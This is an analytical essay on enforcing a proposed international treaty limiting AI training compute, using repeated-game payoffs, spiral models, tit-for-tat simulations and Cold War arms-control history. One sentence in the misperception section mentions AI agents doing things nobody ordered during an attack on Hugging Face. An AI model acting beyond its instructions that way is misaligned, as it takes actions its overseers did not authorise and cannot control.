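Iklé's condition that the consequences must outweigh the gain can be stated more exactly if the two countries in the earlier payoff table face the same choice repeatedly. The payoffs are T (3.2) for an unanswered breach, C (2.5) for mutual restraint, R (1.0) for racing and S (0.6) for lone restraint. Gan's numbers describe a single decision about a pause, so applying them to each round is only an illustration.

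The calculation also needs *d*, the weight that a country puts on the next round compared with this one. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it comes in the next round and 0.81 if it comes in the round after that. The weight reflects both patience and the chance that the agreement will still exist. If a round lasts three months, a payoff a year away keeps about two-thirds of its value when *d* is 0.9 and about 6 per cent when *d* is 0.5. A weight of 0.5 would be appropriate for a government that expects the agreement to collapse within months.

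Suppose each country follows a permanent trigger strategy, so it races for good once it has observed a breach. A country that always complies earns C in every round, which is worth C/(1 − *d*) in total. If detection is certain, a country that cheats earns T once and R in every round after that, worth T + *d*R/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

So even a fairly impatient country would comply if it were sure of being caught.

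Now suppose that the other side detects a breach with probability *q* in each round. Cheating for one round gains T − C, or 0.7. If the other side notices, the cheat loses C − R, or 1.5, in every later round, and that whole stream of losses is worth *d*(C − R)/(1 − *d*) today. Deterrence works if *q* times the future loss is at least as large as the immediate gain, which gives

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(T − C)/(*d*(C − R)).

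When *d* is 0.9, the future loss is 13.5, and a 5 per cent chance of detection per round is enough to deter a breach that gains 0.7. When *d* is 0.5, the loss is only 1.5 and the required chance rises to 47 per cent. Cheating for many rounds instead of one doesn't change these figures, because each extra round brings the same gain and the same risk.

This is the best argument for deterrence. Inspectors don't have to catch most cheats, and the parties don't need a world government to punish them. As the payoff table showed, the threat to race is also credible, at least while the injured country expects its rival to keep racing.

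Inspections can also deter a breach by reducing what a cheat gains from it. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) treats verification as affecting both the chance of catching an evader and the value of the evasion. A state that must hide its chips in small, scattered buildings will train more slowly and at greater expense. If hiding lowers the cheat's payoff by 0.4 in the example, T falls to 2.8, and the detection rate needed to deter an impatient country drops from 47 to 20 per cent.

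In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, written after the attacks of September 2001, Antonia Chayes says verification is meant to reassure parties that comply as well as deter would-be violators. She thought both had seemed achievable during the Cold War, but only on a very limited basis. Reassurance also matters in the repeated game, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by racing immediately.

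The formula also explains Iklé's low opinion of restorative measures. Resuming the race deters cheating in the example because both countries like the agreement much better than racing. Suppose one of them signed under pressure and values mutual restraint at only 1.2. It would gain 2.0 by cheating and lose 0.2 a round from a permanent return to racing, or 1.8 in total when *d* is 0.9, so even certain detection would not deter it. But if the injured side could reduce the cheater's payoff to 0 instead of 1.0, a detection rate of about 19 per cent would be enough. A government that can only threaten to resume training therefore needs better evidence than a signature of how much its rival values the agreement.

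### Where the calculation can fail

If both countries know that the agreement will end after ten rounds, both will breach in the tenth, because there is no future cooperation left to lose. Since both can see this coming, they have no cooperation to lose by breaching in the ninth round either. The same reasoning carries back to the first round, so the agreement never gets started. Plan A, in which the pause would end in 2040, comes uncomfortably close to setting such an end date. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has no expiry date, and they suggest lifting its restrictions only when conditions such as a track record of solving safety problems have been met.

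An uncertain end avoids the backward reasoning but doesn't remove the problem. If governments come to believe that the agreement has only an even chance of surviving another round, *d* can't be higher than 0.5, however patient they are. In the example, a detection rate of 5 per cent was enough while they trusted the agreement to last, but they would now need 47 per cent. An agreement could fail this way even if its inspections didn't change.

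The possibility of a breakout weakens the argument more. The repeated game assumes that a state that cheats undetected will face the same choice again, but a state that reached superintelligence first might never face it again. MIRI, the institute where Scher and his colleagues work, acknowledges in a post about its treaty that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it believes others can't stop it in time. The table shows how the required detection rate changes if an unanswered breach brings a permanent advantage or if the punishment is shorter.

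| Assumption | Detection needed per round, *d* = 0.9 | Detection needed per round, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing resumes for good after a detected breach | 5% | 47% |
| Racing resumes for one round, then both comply again | 52% | 93% |
| An unanswered breach is worth 3.2 in every later round | 35% | 64% |
| An unanswered breach is worth 10 in every later round | 84% | 91% |

In the last two rows, the injured side has to detect the breach and respond before the cheating side has won, which gets harder as the response window shrinks. Patience also helps much less, because a patient government cares more about both future punishment and a permanent prize. At a prize of 10, the two columns are nearly the same.

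The size of the prize depends on what a leader believes. Scher and colleagues think that whoever builds superintelligence with present methods will probably lose control of it and die with everyone else. A leader who agreed would see no prize and would not need to be deterred. Scher and colleagues worry about leaders who think they could control it, who may value the prize at far more than 10.

Punishment also hurts the country that imposes it. Suppose B catches A cheating, and A apologises and offers to comply again. B would earn 2.5 a round by accepting and 1.0 by racing as it had threatened. If B accepts straight away, A keeps its gain of 0.7 and has learned that cheating is safe. A single round of racing would be easier for B to go through with than a permanent race, but the second row of the table shows that this weaker punishment deters even a patient cheat only if the chance of being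 caught is better than even. The formula also leaves out the possibility that B punishes A because of a false alarm, and a permanent punishment would make that mistake very damaging.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how a country can make a threat believable when carrying it out would also hurt that country. His *The Art of Commitment* discusses proposals to authorize military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, which would take the decision away from more hesitant people. A less alarming version, which Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft, is to build new AI chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries. If a country left the agreement, the others could stop approving its chips. A government reluctant to impose a penalty might be more willing to withhold approval.

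### What the draft treaty prescribes

Scher and colleagues set out a procedure for suspected breaches in more detail than any company's framework does. First, a state that discovers a training run over the limit on its own territory must stop the run and report it to the treaty's technical body. The run may resume only with that body's approval. This rule suits accidental breaches, such as when an engineer restarts a failed run and forgets to add up the total compute.

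If another state raises the suspicion, the procedure has these steps:

1. The concerned state notifies the suspected one and informs the treaty's director-general and Executive Council. The suspected state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, the concerned state may ask the council for help and request a challenge inspection. Once the council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it.
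3. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Protective Actions include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. They are a last resort. Except in urgent cases, states should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
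5. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against measured action, and the council reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

The five-day deadline is half the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar request. Scher and colleagues hope it is short enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting, though they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

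The council is the weak point. It needs consensus to approve an inspection, and its first members would be the United States and China, the two states most able to attempt a breakout. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centre. The procedure looks much stronger against a smaller country that both want to stop.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting any party with credible evidence take a Protective Action without the council's permission. In the definitions, Scher and colleagues also have states presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This saves states from having to prove intent, which would be slow and perhaps impossible. But an honest accounting error could then count as an attempt to build superintelligence if another state finds it first.

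The procedure never allows the injured state to respond by resuming its own training. The treaty therefore relies on a different threat from the trigger strategy's and omits the restorative measures that Iklé described. This follows from the treaty's purpose, since Scher and colleagues believe that a second race to superintelligence would only add to the danger from the first.

They restrict withdrawal for the same reason. A state must give 12 months' notice and spend that time removing or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. Without this rule, a state that had given notice would have little left to lose by cheating before it left. After leaving, it is still subject to Protective Actions if it works towards superintelligence. A state that wanted to leave and resume training because another had cheated would face the same terms as the one that cheated.

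Scher and colleagues spell out enforcement, which many treaties leave implicit, because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will follow a breach. They concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI expects that states with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt that they can stop a rival's project. They would then be carrying out the trigger strategy, in violation of the treaty.

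## The case that misread breaches start needless retaliation

A government that wrongly concludes its rival has exceeded a compute limit will respond as it would to a real breach. The rival knows it has complied, so it sees the punishment as an unprovoked breach and has its own reason to retaliate. The argument for deterrence assumes instead that parties punish only real breaches. People who worry about this sequence accept that threats can deter, but they think a policy of prompt punishment will also hit parties that have kept to the limit, and that one mistaken punishment can lead to many more.

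### Deterrence and the spiral

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the standard version of this worry in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which compares two explanations of conflict. In the deterrence model, the danger comes from an aggressor that doubts the strength or resolve of the states opposing it. Concessions confirm its doubts, so it demands more. In the spiral model, the danger comes from states that mainly want to be safe but mistake each other for aggressors. One arms or makes a threat, the other feels less safe and does the same, and each treats the other's reaction as proof that it was right. The usual examples are the 1930s for the deterrence model and the lead-up to war in 1914 for the spiral model.

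A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare calls the models "similar in kind and opposite in substance". In both, a state wrongly expects its policy to make a rival comply, but the models imply opposite responses. Suppose A discovers that B is building an undeclared data centre. If B is testing A's resolve, silence will encourage it. If B is building because it fears A, a threat will make it build faster, so choosing the wrong model can be worse than doing nothing.

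Stephen Van Evera complains in *Three Types of Spirals* that Jervis left some of the detail open. He defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds itself and distinguishes three types by their causes. One comes from the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if it does not intend to threaten them.

Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), traces the problem to the lack of an authority above states, which makes it hard even for contented states to reach goals they share. He argues that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI computing meets the second condition, because chips bought to serve customers can also train a new model. It also meets the first condition if leaders expect that whoever builds superintelligence soonest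 will win a decisive advantage, because they then have little reason to wait and see what a rival's new cluster is for.

Jervis also stressed the importance of how much a state loses when it is exploited. In the earlier payoff table, a government that waits one round for an explanation lowers its payoff by 0.4 if its suspicion is correct. If the payoff for lone restraint were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the loss would be only 0.1, and the government could more safely ask questions before it retaliated.

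### Why a rival looks worse than it is

Two of the biases Jervis described make a spiral more likely. Leaders tend to see a rival government as more unified than it is, and to see its actions as parts of a plan. They know about the quarrels and mistakes in their own government but see only the results of a rival's. Suppose in one month a Chinese company exceeds the compute limit through an accounting error, a province approves a large data centre, and a ministry is slow to issue visas to inspectors. Officials in Washington could easily read these events as preparation for a breakout. Officials in Beijing could make the same mistake about an American company's new model and an unrelated change in export rules. AI agents may add to the confusion by doing things nobody ordered, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

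Leaders also tend to assume that their own good intentions are obvious. If A enlarges a cluster to run safety tests and B protests, A's leaders may reason that B must know the cluster is harmless, so the protest must be a pretext. Their mistake is to assume that B knows what they know, when B may be protesting because it is afraid.

American missile-defence tests in the 1980s show how a misreading can arise even when officials take the rules seriously. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted such tests, and Congress insisted that the Reagan administration follow its stricter reading. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how a legal unit in the Defense Department checked each planned test against detailed internal rules. It usually approved a test because the device had too little power or some other design limit, which outsiders couldn't necessarily see. The rules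 were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes grant that the unit applied its rules conscientiously, but they doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. An AI developer could likewise follow a careful private rule about which computations count as training and be surprised when its rival doesn't trust the total.

An agreement can make a misreading more damaging. Chayes and Chayes argue that if there had been no ABM Treaty, the United States would have answered a Soviet missile-defence system with a system of its own or some other suitable move. Building the same system in violation of the treaty would have brought "a hostile reaction across the board". A compute limit could have the same effect. It should give each side fewer large training runs to worry about, but each suspected run would look like bad faith as well as competition.

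Threats can also fail when both sides have the facts right. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis points out that deterrence depends on how much harm the threatened state expects and how likely it thinks that harm is, and the state making the threat may misjudge either. It may even threaten something the other side wants. For example, officials who want their country to make its own chips might welcome a chip embargo.

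How often misperception causes conflict is hard to establish. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, pays particular attention to how hard it is to identify misperceptions and assess their effects. Scholars study the beliefs of leaders who went to war more closely than those of leaders who stayed at peace. Leaders may misread one another just as often in peacetime without conflict resulting.

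### What one error does to tit for tat

Occasional random errors are enough to start the spiral, even if leaders are unbiased, when both parties follow strict reciprocity. The best-known version of strict reciprocity is tit for tat, which won the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. A party using tit for tat complies in the first round and then copies whatever it last saw its rival do.

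Suppose A and B are both complying and using tit for tat when A's inspectors wrongly report that B has breached. In the next round A breaches, while B complies because it saw A comply. In the round after that, B breaches in response, and A complies because B complied the round before. They continue to take turns retaliating. With the payoffs used earlier, each side alternates between 3.2 and 0.6, an average of 1.9 a round instead of the 2.5 it would get if both complied.

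A second error can end the alternation in two ways. If the party due to retaliate overlooks the breach, both return to compliance. If the party due to comply sees a breach where there was none, both breach at once and keep racing until another error occurs. When each party misreads its rival with the same small probability in every round, errors lead into each of the four outcomes as often as out of it, so in the long run the pair spends equal time in mutual restraint, a race, and each of the two one-sided breaches. The average payoff falls to (2.5 + 3.2 + 0.6 + 1.0)/4, or 1.825.

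The long-run figure is the same whether the parties err in one round in ten or one in a thousand. Fewer errors only delay the decline, but the delay may be long enough to matter. If a round lasts three months and each side misreads the other 1 per cent of the time, there is still about a 52 per cent chance that both will be complying after ten years, and the expected payoff in that round is about 2.14. The parties to a two-year agreement might never notice the problem.

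### Forgiving some breaches

One remedy is a forgiving strategy such as generous tit for tat. A party using it complies when its rival complies and forgives each observed breach with a fixed probability. That probability should be as high as possible without making cheating worthwhile.

Suppose B breaches once and then goes back to complying. It gains T − C, or 0.7, in that round. In the next round A retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, which lowers B's payoff by the difference between mutual and lone restraint, C − S, or 1.9. The breach has no net benefit for B if 1.9(1 − *g*) is at least 0.7, so *g* can be at most 1 − (T − C)/(C − S), which is 0.63.

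If B instead breaches in every round, it gets 3.2 whenever A forgives and 1.0 whenever A retaliates. This plan is no better than complying if *g* is at most (C − R)/(T − R), or 0.68. A has to deter both plans, so it should use the smaller limit, 0.63.

The table shows what each party earns on average in the long run if both forgive at the same rate. The last column shows how well a rival would do by breaching in every round, assuming no errors.

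| Share of observed breaches forgiven | 1% errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | Rival that always breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tit for tat) | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.41 | 2.20 | 2.08 | 1.22 |
| 63% | 2.49 | 2.47 | 2.44 | 2.39 |
| All | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 3.20 |

When errors are rare, forgiving one breach in ten recovers most of what strict tit for tat loses, and a persistent cheat gains very little from that forgiveness. A government with good inspectors therefore doesn't need to forgive nearly as often as the formula allows.

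A party using contrite tit for tat keeps track of who was in the wrong. If it breaches by mistake, it accepts one round of retaliation without responding in kind, and both sides then return to compliance. Suppose one of state A's companies accidentally exceeds the limit. State B matches the breach, but A recognises that it breached first and keeps complying, so B returns to compliance too. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes a somewhat similar approach by requiring a state to stop and report its own excessive runs.

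Contrition repairs an error of action, because the party that made the error knows about it, but it doesn't repair an error of perception. If A's inspectors wrongly report a breach, A retaliates and thinks it is justified. B knows it complied, so it thinks A is in the wrong and retaliates. A then sees what looks like a second unprovoked breach. Both parties are following the rule, but they disagree about who should be contrite, so they take turns retaliating, just as they would under tit for tat.

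Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generous and contrite tit for tat using tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis. The generous version did very well against players that had not adapted to errors, but the contrite version was even better at quickly restoring cooperation with players that had. The errors in the study were random failures to carry out a choice, the kind of error that contrition can repair, so the result applies better to accidental training runs than to faulty intelligence.

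### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Forgiveness is needed even when both parties have good grounds to comply, because they can't simply conclude that an apparent breach must be an error and ignore it. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter explained why in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984).

In one economic model, the members of a cartel agree to restrict output. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce, and the price can fall because a firm secretly overproduces or because demand is weak. The firms agree that whenever the price drops below a set level, they will all compete for a fixed period before restricting output again. If the set level and the period are right, no firm cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand, and every firm knows this. They still have to fight the price war, because if they ignored low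 prices, firms could overproduce without being punished.

Suppose two sides with the example payoffs share a monitoring system that raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of rounds when both comply, and an alarm in 52 per cent of rounds when one breaches. After an alarm, both sides race for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the limit. If each side values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now, one round of racing isn't quite enough to deter a breach, but two rounds are. With two rounds, neither side ever breaches, but false alarms keep them racing nearly 4 per cent of the time, and the average payoff is 2.44. Under a permanent trigger strategy, the first false alarm would end the agreement, after 50 rounds on average.

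George Downs and David Rocke applied this reasoning to arms control in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). States usually have only uncertain estimates of each other's arsenals, and these estimates play the same role as the price in the cartel case. A state that retaliates whenever an estimate exceeds the agreed level will keep restarting the arms race, so it does better to allow a margin and limit how long it retaliates.

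A margin for error also lets some real breaches go unpunished. Suppose intelligence agencies estimate the size of a rival's largest training run with a standard error equal to 30 per cent of the limit, and the rival trains exactly at the limit. A state that retaliates when the estimate is more than 30 per cent over the limit will punish this compliant rival about 16 per cent of the time. Widening the margin to 60 per cent reduces this to about 2 per cent, but a rival that exceeds the limit by 30 per cent will then escape retaliation about 84 per cent of the time.

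The firms in the cartel also all see the same price, so they know when the punishment has started and when it will end. But if A acts on secret intelligence, B may not know what A thinks it saw or how long the retaliation will last. A technical body that reported the same findings to both sides would make an AI agreement more like Green and Porter's cartel, although its mistakes would mislead both at once.

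### How people behave when moves can go wrong

Laboratory experiments can show whether people forgive as the theory recommends. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas on computers. To cooperate, a player paid a cost to give the other player a benefit 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as large, depending on the session. After each round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing, which is close to giving the next round a weight of 0.9.

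In the main sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with a probability of 1 in 8. Players learned when this happened to their own move but not when it happened to their partner's, so they couldn't tell whether a partner who defected had meant to. Other sessions, all with the highest benefit, had an error rate of 1 in 16 or no imposed errors.

When the benefit was at least twice the cost, players cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds despite the frequent errors, compared with 32 per cent at the lowest benefit. Fudenberg and colleagues also measured leniency, which is how often a player kept cooperating straight after a partner's first defection. They counted as forgiveness a return to cooperation after punishing. At the highest benefit, both were more common when errors could occur:

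| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Many participants wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time and had punished only after two or three defections. They seem to have done so for strategic reasons, since players who gave away more money in a separate task were no more likely to be lenient.

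Lenient strategies also scored well, provided the gains from cooperation were large enough. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using, then simulated how each would score against that mixture. The table gives the expected points per game with an error rate of 1 in 8.

| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 times cost | Benefit 2.5 times cost | Benefit 4 times cost |
|---|---|---|---|
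| Always defect | 3.73 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Permanent trigger | 3.02 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Tit for tat | 2.40 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 13.27 | 28.13 |

Tit for two tats punishes only after two defections in a row. At the highest benefit, it earned almost a quarter more than the permanent trigger, which often stopped cooperating because of a computer error. At the lowest benefit, the ranking was almost reversed, and always defecting did best. Gan's payoffs don't fit this format exactly, but they would correspond to a benefit of roughly 3 to 5 times the cost, where leniency does well.

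A sizeable minority of players defected in more than 85 per cent of rounds even when this earned them much less, including 16 per cent of players when the benefit of cooperating was highest. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had no chance to learn that it earned more. For the same reason, a government that always assumes the worst of its rival could fail to learn that cooperation would benefit it.

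FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* records one replication, from 2016, and classes it as successful. But the players in the experiment knew the exact error rate, had only a few dollars at stake and could recover from any single defection. A government that suspected a breakout would have none of these advantages. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that people automatically retaliate at the first sign of a breach when they know errors are common.

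### Management or enforcement

If most apparent breaches have innocent causes, a party might do better to treat them as problems to solve than as offences to punish. Chayes and Chayes make this case for treaties in general. They think states seldom break treaties deliberately, and that most non-compliance occurs because the text is ambiguous, a government lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the changes the treaty requires take time.

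A government's capacity to enforce a limit matters especially for AI. Any government can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not conducting them. To meet a limit on sulphur dioxide, however, it has to regulate power stations and drivers, and it may try hard and fail. A compute limit would resemble the sulphur dioxide limit wherever private companies own most of the chips. Even rich states have trouble regulating private companies. Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany despite both countries' export controls. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it covers, mostly because poorer countries lacked the expertise.

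People who take this view would respond to a suspected breach with consultation, technical help and better procedures for settling disputes. They also want parties to be more open about what they are doing. Chayes and Chayes warn that retaliation over a minor violation can set off a long exchange of reprisals, as in the tit-for-tat example.

They offer less evidence than their confidence suggests. They acknowledge that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties overall, and they present the general tendency to comply as a useful assumption. Their claim that deliberate violations are rare rests largely on familiarity with foreign affairs.

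Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but explain this differently. States choose which treaties to sign, and most treaties ask them to do little that they wouldn't have done anyway. Such treaties need hardly any enforcement, but that is weak evidence about how much enforcement more demanding treaties need.

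They illustrate the problem with a school official who wants to know whether budget cuts that eliminated three-quarters of rehearsals have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

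Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. To enforce a cut of 5 per cent, each must be ready to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

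A shallow AI agreement, such as a training limit far above anything developers planned to build, would probably have an excellent compliance record and change almost nothing. The limit of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose would be deep, since it would forbid runs as large as some that companies have already carried out. For such a limit, the reply by Downs and colleagues is more persuasive than the record of ordinary treaties.

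Green and Porter's result implies that deeper agreements are more vulnerable to false alarms. In the monitoring example, a breach gained 0.7, and two rounds of racing were enough to deter it. If a deeper agreement made the gain four times as large, the race would have to last six rounds. The parties would spend about 11 per cent of their time racing instead of 4 per cent, even if neither cheated. Better monitoring would reduce this damage, and both sides of the debate have reason to want it.

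### How a rival can exploit forgiveness

Forgiveness protects parties against their own mistakes, but a rival can breach on purpose if it can predict that it will be forgiven. If A uses tit for two tats and there are no errors, B can breach every other round and never face retaliation. With the example payoffs, B averages 2.85 and A averages 1.55, so A would do better to race if it knew the pattern would continue.

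Fudenberg and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. At the two highest benefit levels, a player who defected in the first round and then switched to tit for two tats would have earned slightly more than with any strategy people actually used. The advantage over the best cooperative strategy was less than 1 per cent, which may be why nobody seems to have discovered this approach. Some participants reported cooperating at first and then defecting in the hope that their partner would blame the computer. An AI developer with a history of honest accounting errors could similarly breach a limit on purpose and hope that its rival would assume another error.

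Random forgiveness is harder to exploit than a fixed allowance, since B can't know in advance which breaches A will overlook. But the safe rate of 63 per cent assumes that errors are rare and that B cares as much about the next round as about this one. If each side misreads the other 10 per cent of the time, the safe rate falls to about 54 per cent, because retaliation then depends less on what B did. If errors are rare but B cares only half as much about the next round as about this one, the safe rate falls to about 26 per cent. Poor verification therefore increases the need for forgiveness, but also the risk that B will exploit it. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) reports a similar trade-off, in which the strategies that cope best with errors are as forgiving as possible but also easier to exploit.

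States sometimes test what a rival will tolerate. The ABM Treaty required certain radars to be on a country's periphery. The Soviet Union placed some of these up to 400 kilometres from its border, and later broke the treaty by building one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres inland. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought American silence about the earlier radars encouraged the choice of Krasnoyarsk.

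A party can limit this risk by forgiving small breaches and answering large ones. It might overlook a training run 20 per cent over the limit but respond to one at five times the limit, which could be a breakout. Rivals would probably learn to train at 20 per cent over. Chayes and Chayes give a similar example of American drivers, who average perhaps ten miles an hour above the speed limit without worrying the police. Negotiators who expected rivals to exceed the limit slightly could set the written limit below the level they were prepared to accept.

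## The case that many breaches go unanswered

Governments may overlook even breaches they are fairly sure about, because responding looks worse than carrying on as before. If they usually overlook them, deterrence and spirals of retaliation will both be rarer than theorists expect, since both depend on someone responding.

### What a response costs

In the earlier payoff table, B does better to resume racing after a full breach by A. Suppose instead that A exceeds the limit modestly, and B's payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.3. If B races for one round to punish A, it gets 1.0 instead of 2.3, a loss of 1.3. If A then returns to the limit, B gains 0.2 in every later round, which is worth 1.8 today if B gives each round a weight of 0.9 relative to the one before. Punishing A is therefore worthwhile only if B is at least 72 per cent sure that it will work. At a weight of 0.8, the later gains are worth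 only 0.8, and B does better to leave the breach unanswered even if it is certain that punishment would work.

A minister who faces an election next year may not care enough about the future to justify a severe response to a breach. Milder responses, such as a private query, are easier to justify but deter cheating less.

The cost of a response also falls on particular people. If Washington answered a Chinese breach with a chip embargo, American chip makers would know exactly which sales they had lost, while everyone else would gain an uncertain amount of safety. Tom Davidson makes this point in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* and says that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. He overstates this a little, since the Commerce Department was still tightening its rules on rented computing power in November 2026. Even so, an embargo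 would face organised opposition from the first day, and the people it protected might hardly notice it.

### Senator Wallop's four reasons

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming, made the best-known Cold War version of this argument in his 1983 article "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?" He sat on the Senate's intelligence committee and had advised the negotiators of the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The article reached President Reagan that October with a recommendation from the national security adviser. A copy is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), a folder of White House papers.

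Wallop took up Iklé's question about what follows detection and gave four reasons why democracies do so little:

1. Violators seldom confess, so politicians fear that their evidence won't convince the public. Those who staked their reputations on the agreement also fear that it will look like a failure.
2. A leader who announces a violation has to propose a remedy, which will probably be expensive and frightening. Wallop cites the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from saying that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles.
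3. More talks are always coming, so it never seems a good time to accuse the other side. Meanwhile the violator grows stronger, which gives the injured country even more reason to want a settlement.
4. Each ally can point to another ally's caution as a reason for its own.

The second reason could make responding to a breach of an AI agreement especially awkward. A government that had told voters the compute limit kept them safe would have to announce that a rival had broken it. It might then have to propose its own large training run, after calling such runs dangerous.

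Wallop was an advocate, and his evidence is weaker than his account of politicians' motives. He had opposed the 1979 SALT II treaty and thought that dictatorships used arms control to disarm democracies. Several of his examples were not clear breaches, even as he described them. He conceded that the Soviet Union had stretched a definition, not directly violated the agreement, when it replaced single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried several. He also thought that nobody could prove what five large Soviet radars were for until a war began.

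Wallop's treatment of nuclear tests has a different problem, which is that most of the alleged breaches may not have happened. Another senator, James McClure, charged that at least 15 Soviet tests had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Joseph Biden, then also a senator, cited two geophysicists who blamed a faulty conversion from seismic readings to explosive yield. Wallop replied that government geophysicists had lobbied for a new conversion because they disliked the old one's results. He gave no evidence of that motive, and he admitted there was little reason to prefer either method, though he said a few tests exceeded the limit on both. If most of the alleged breaches came from a bad conversion, the United States was right not to punish them.

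The American response was stronger than the article's title suggests. Wallop mentions one new American missile and plans for two more, and the Senate never approved SALT II. In January 1984, Reagan sent Congress a report that publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations. These responses were slow and didn't bring the Soviet Union back into compliance, but a Soviet planner would have been wrong to expect no response.

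### The same argument about China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the think tank NIPP, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants AI limits because it is behind and intends to cheat. They say American courts would make American companies obey the limits, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They expect the democracies to do little about the cheating. Their main precedent is again the Treaty of Versailles, whose other parties knew Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to enforce it.

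This paper is also advocacy for denying China advanced chips and the tools to make them. Dodge and Hochberg present Beijing's intention to cheat as a fact and support it mainly with complaints about its conduct in trade. Their history covers only failures and offers no comparison with a treaty that the parties kept. According to a note at the end, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section on the current state of AI, and the section's ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of the authors. That section includes the claims that verification is almost impossible and that a treaty has "essentially zero" chance of restraining autocracies. These claims need more support than the paper gives them, though Claude's involvement doesn't make them false.

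Dodge and Hochberg's alternative is for the United States and its allies to enforce export controls more strictly, but their own examples also count against it. They report that Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments hesitate to enforce rules that they wrote themselves and can change without China's consent, a policy of denial needs the same political will as an agreement.

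Their claim that American institutions prevent Washington from cheating while an agreement is in force does help to explain why some breaches go unanswered. If the claim is right, the United States couldn't quietly match a rival's breach. It would have to suspend or leave the agreement publicly, and a president might think that too drastic a response to a modest overshoot.

### Breaches by small steps

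A party that understands this reluctance can keep each breach too small for its rivals to risk a crisis over. Suppose a treaty body reviews every party's largest training run each quarter. One party starts at the limit, and its largest run is 10 per cent bigger at each review than at the last. Its rivals react only to a rise of more than 15 per cent between reviews, so none of these increases prompts a response.

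The party is at 1.1 times the limit at the first review, 1.21 times at the second and 1.61 times at the fifth. After ten reviews, or two and a half years, it is at 2.6 times the limit and has provoked no response. With steps of just under 15 per cent, it would have reached about four times the limit by then. Four times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose is about the size of DeepSeek-R1's training run.

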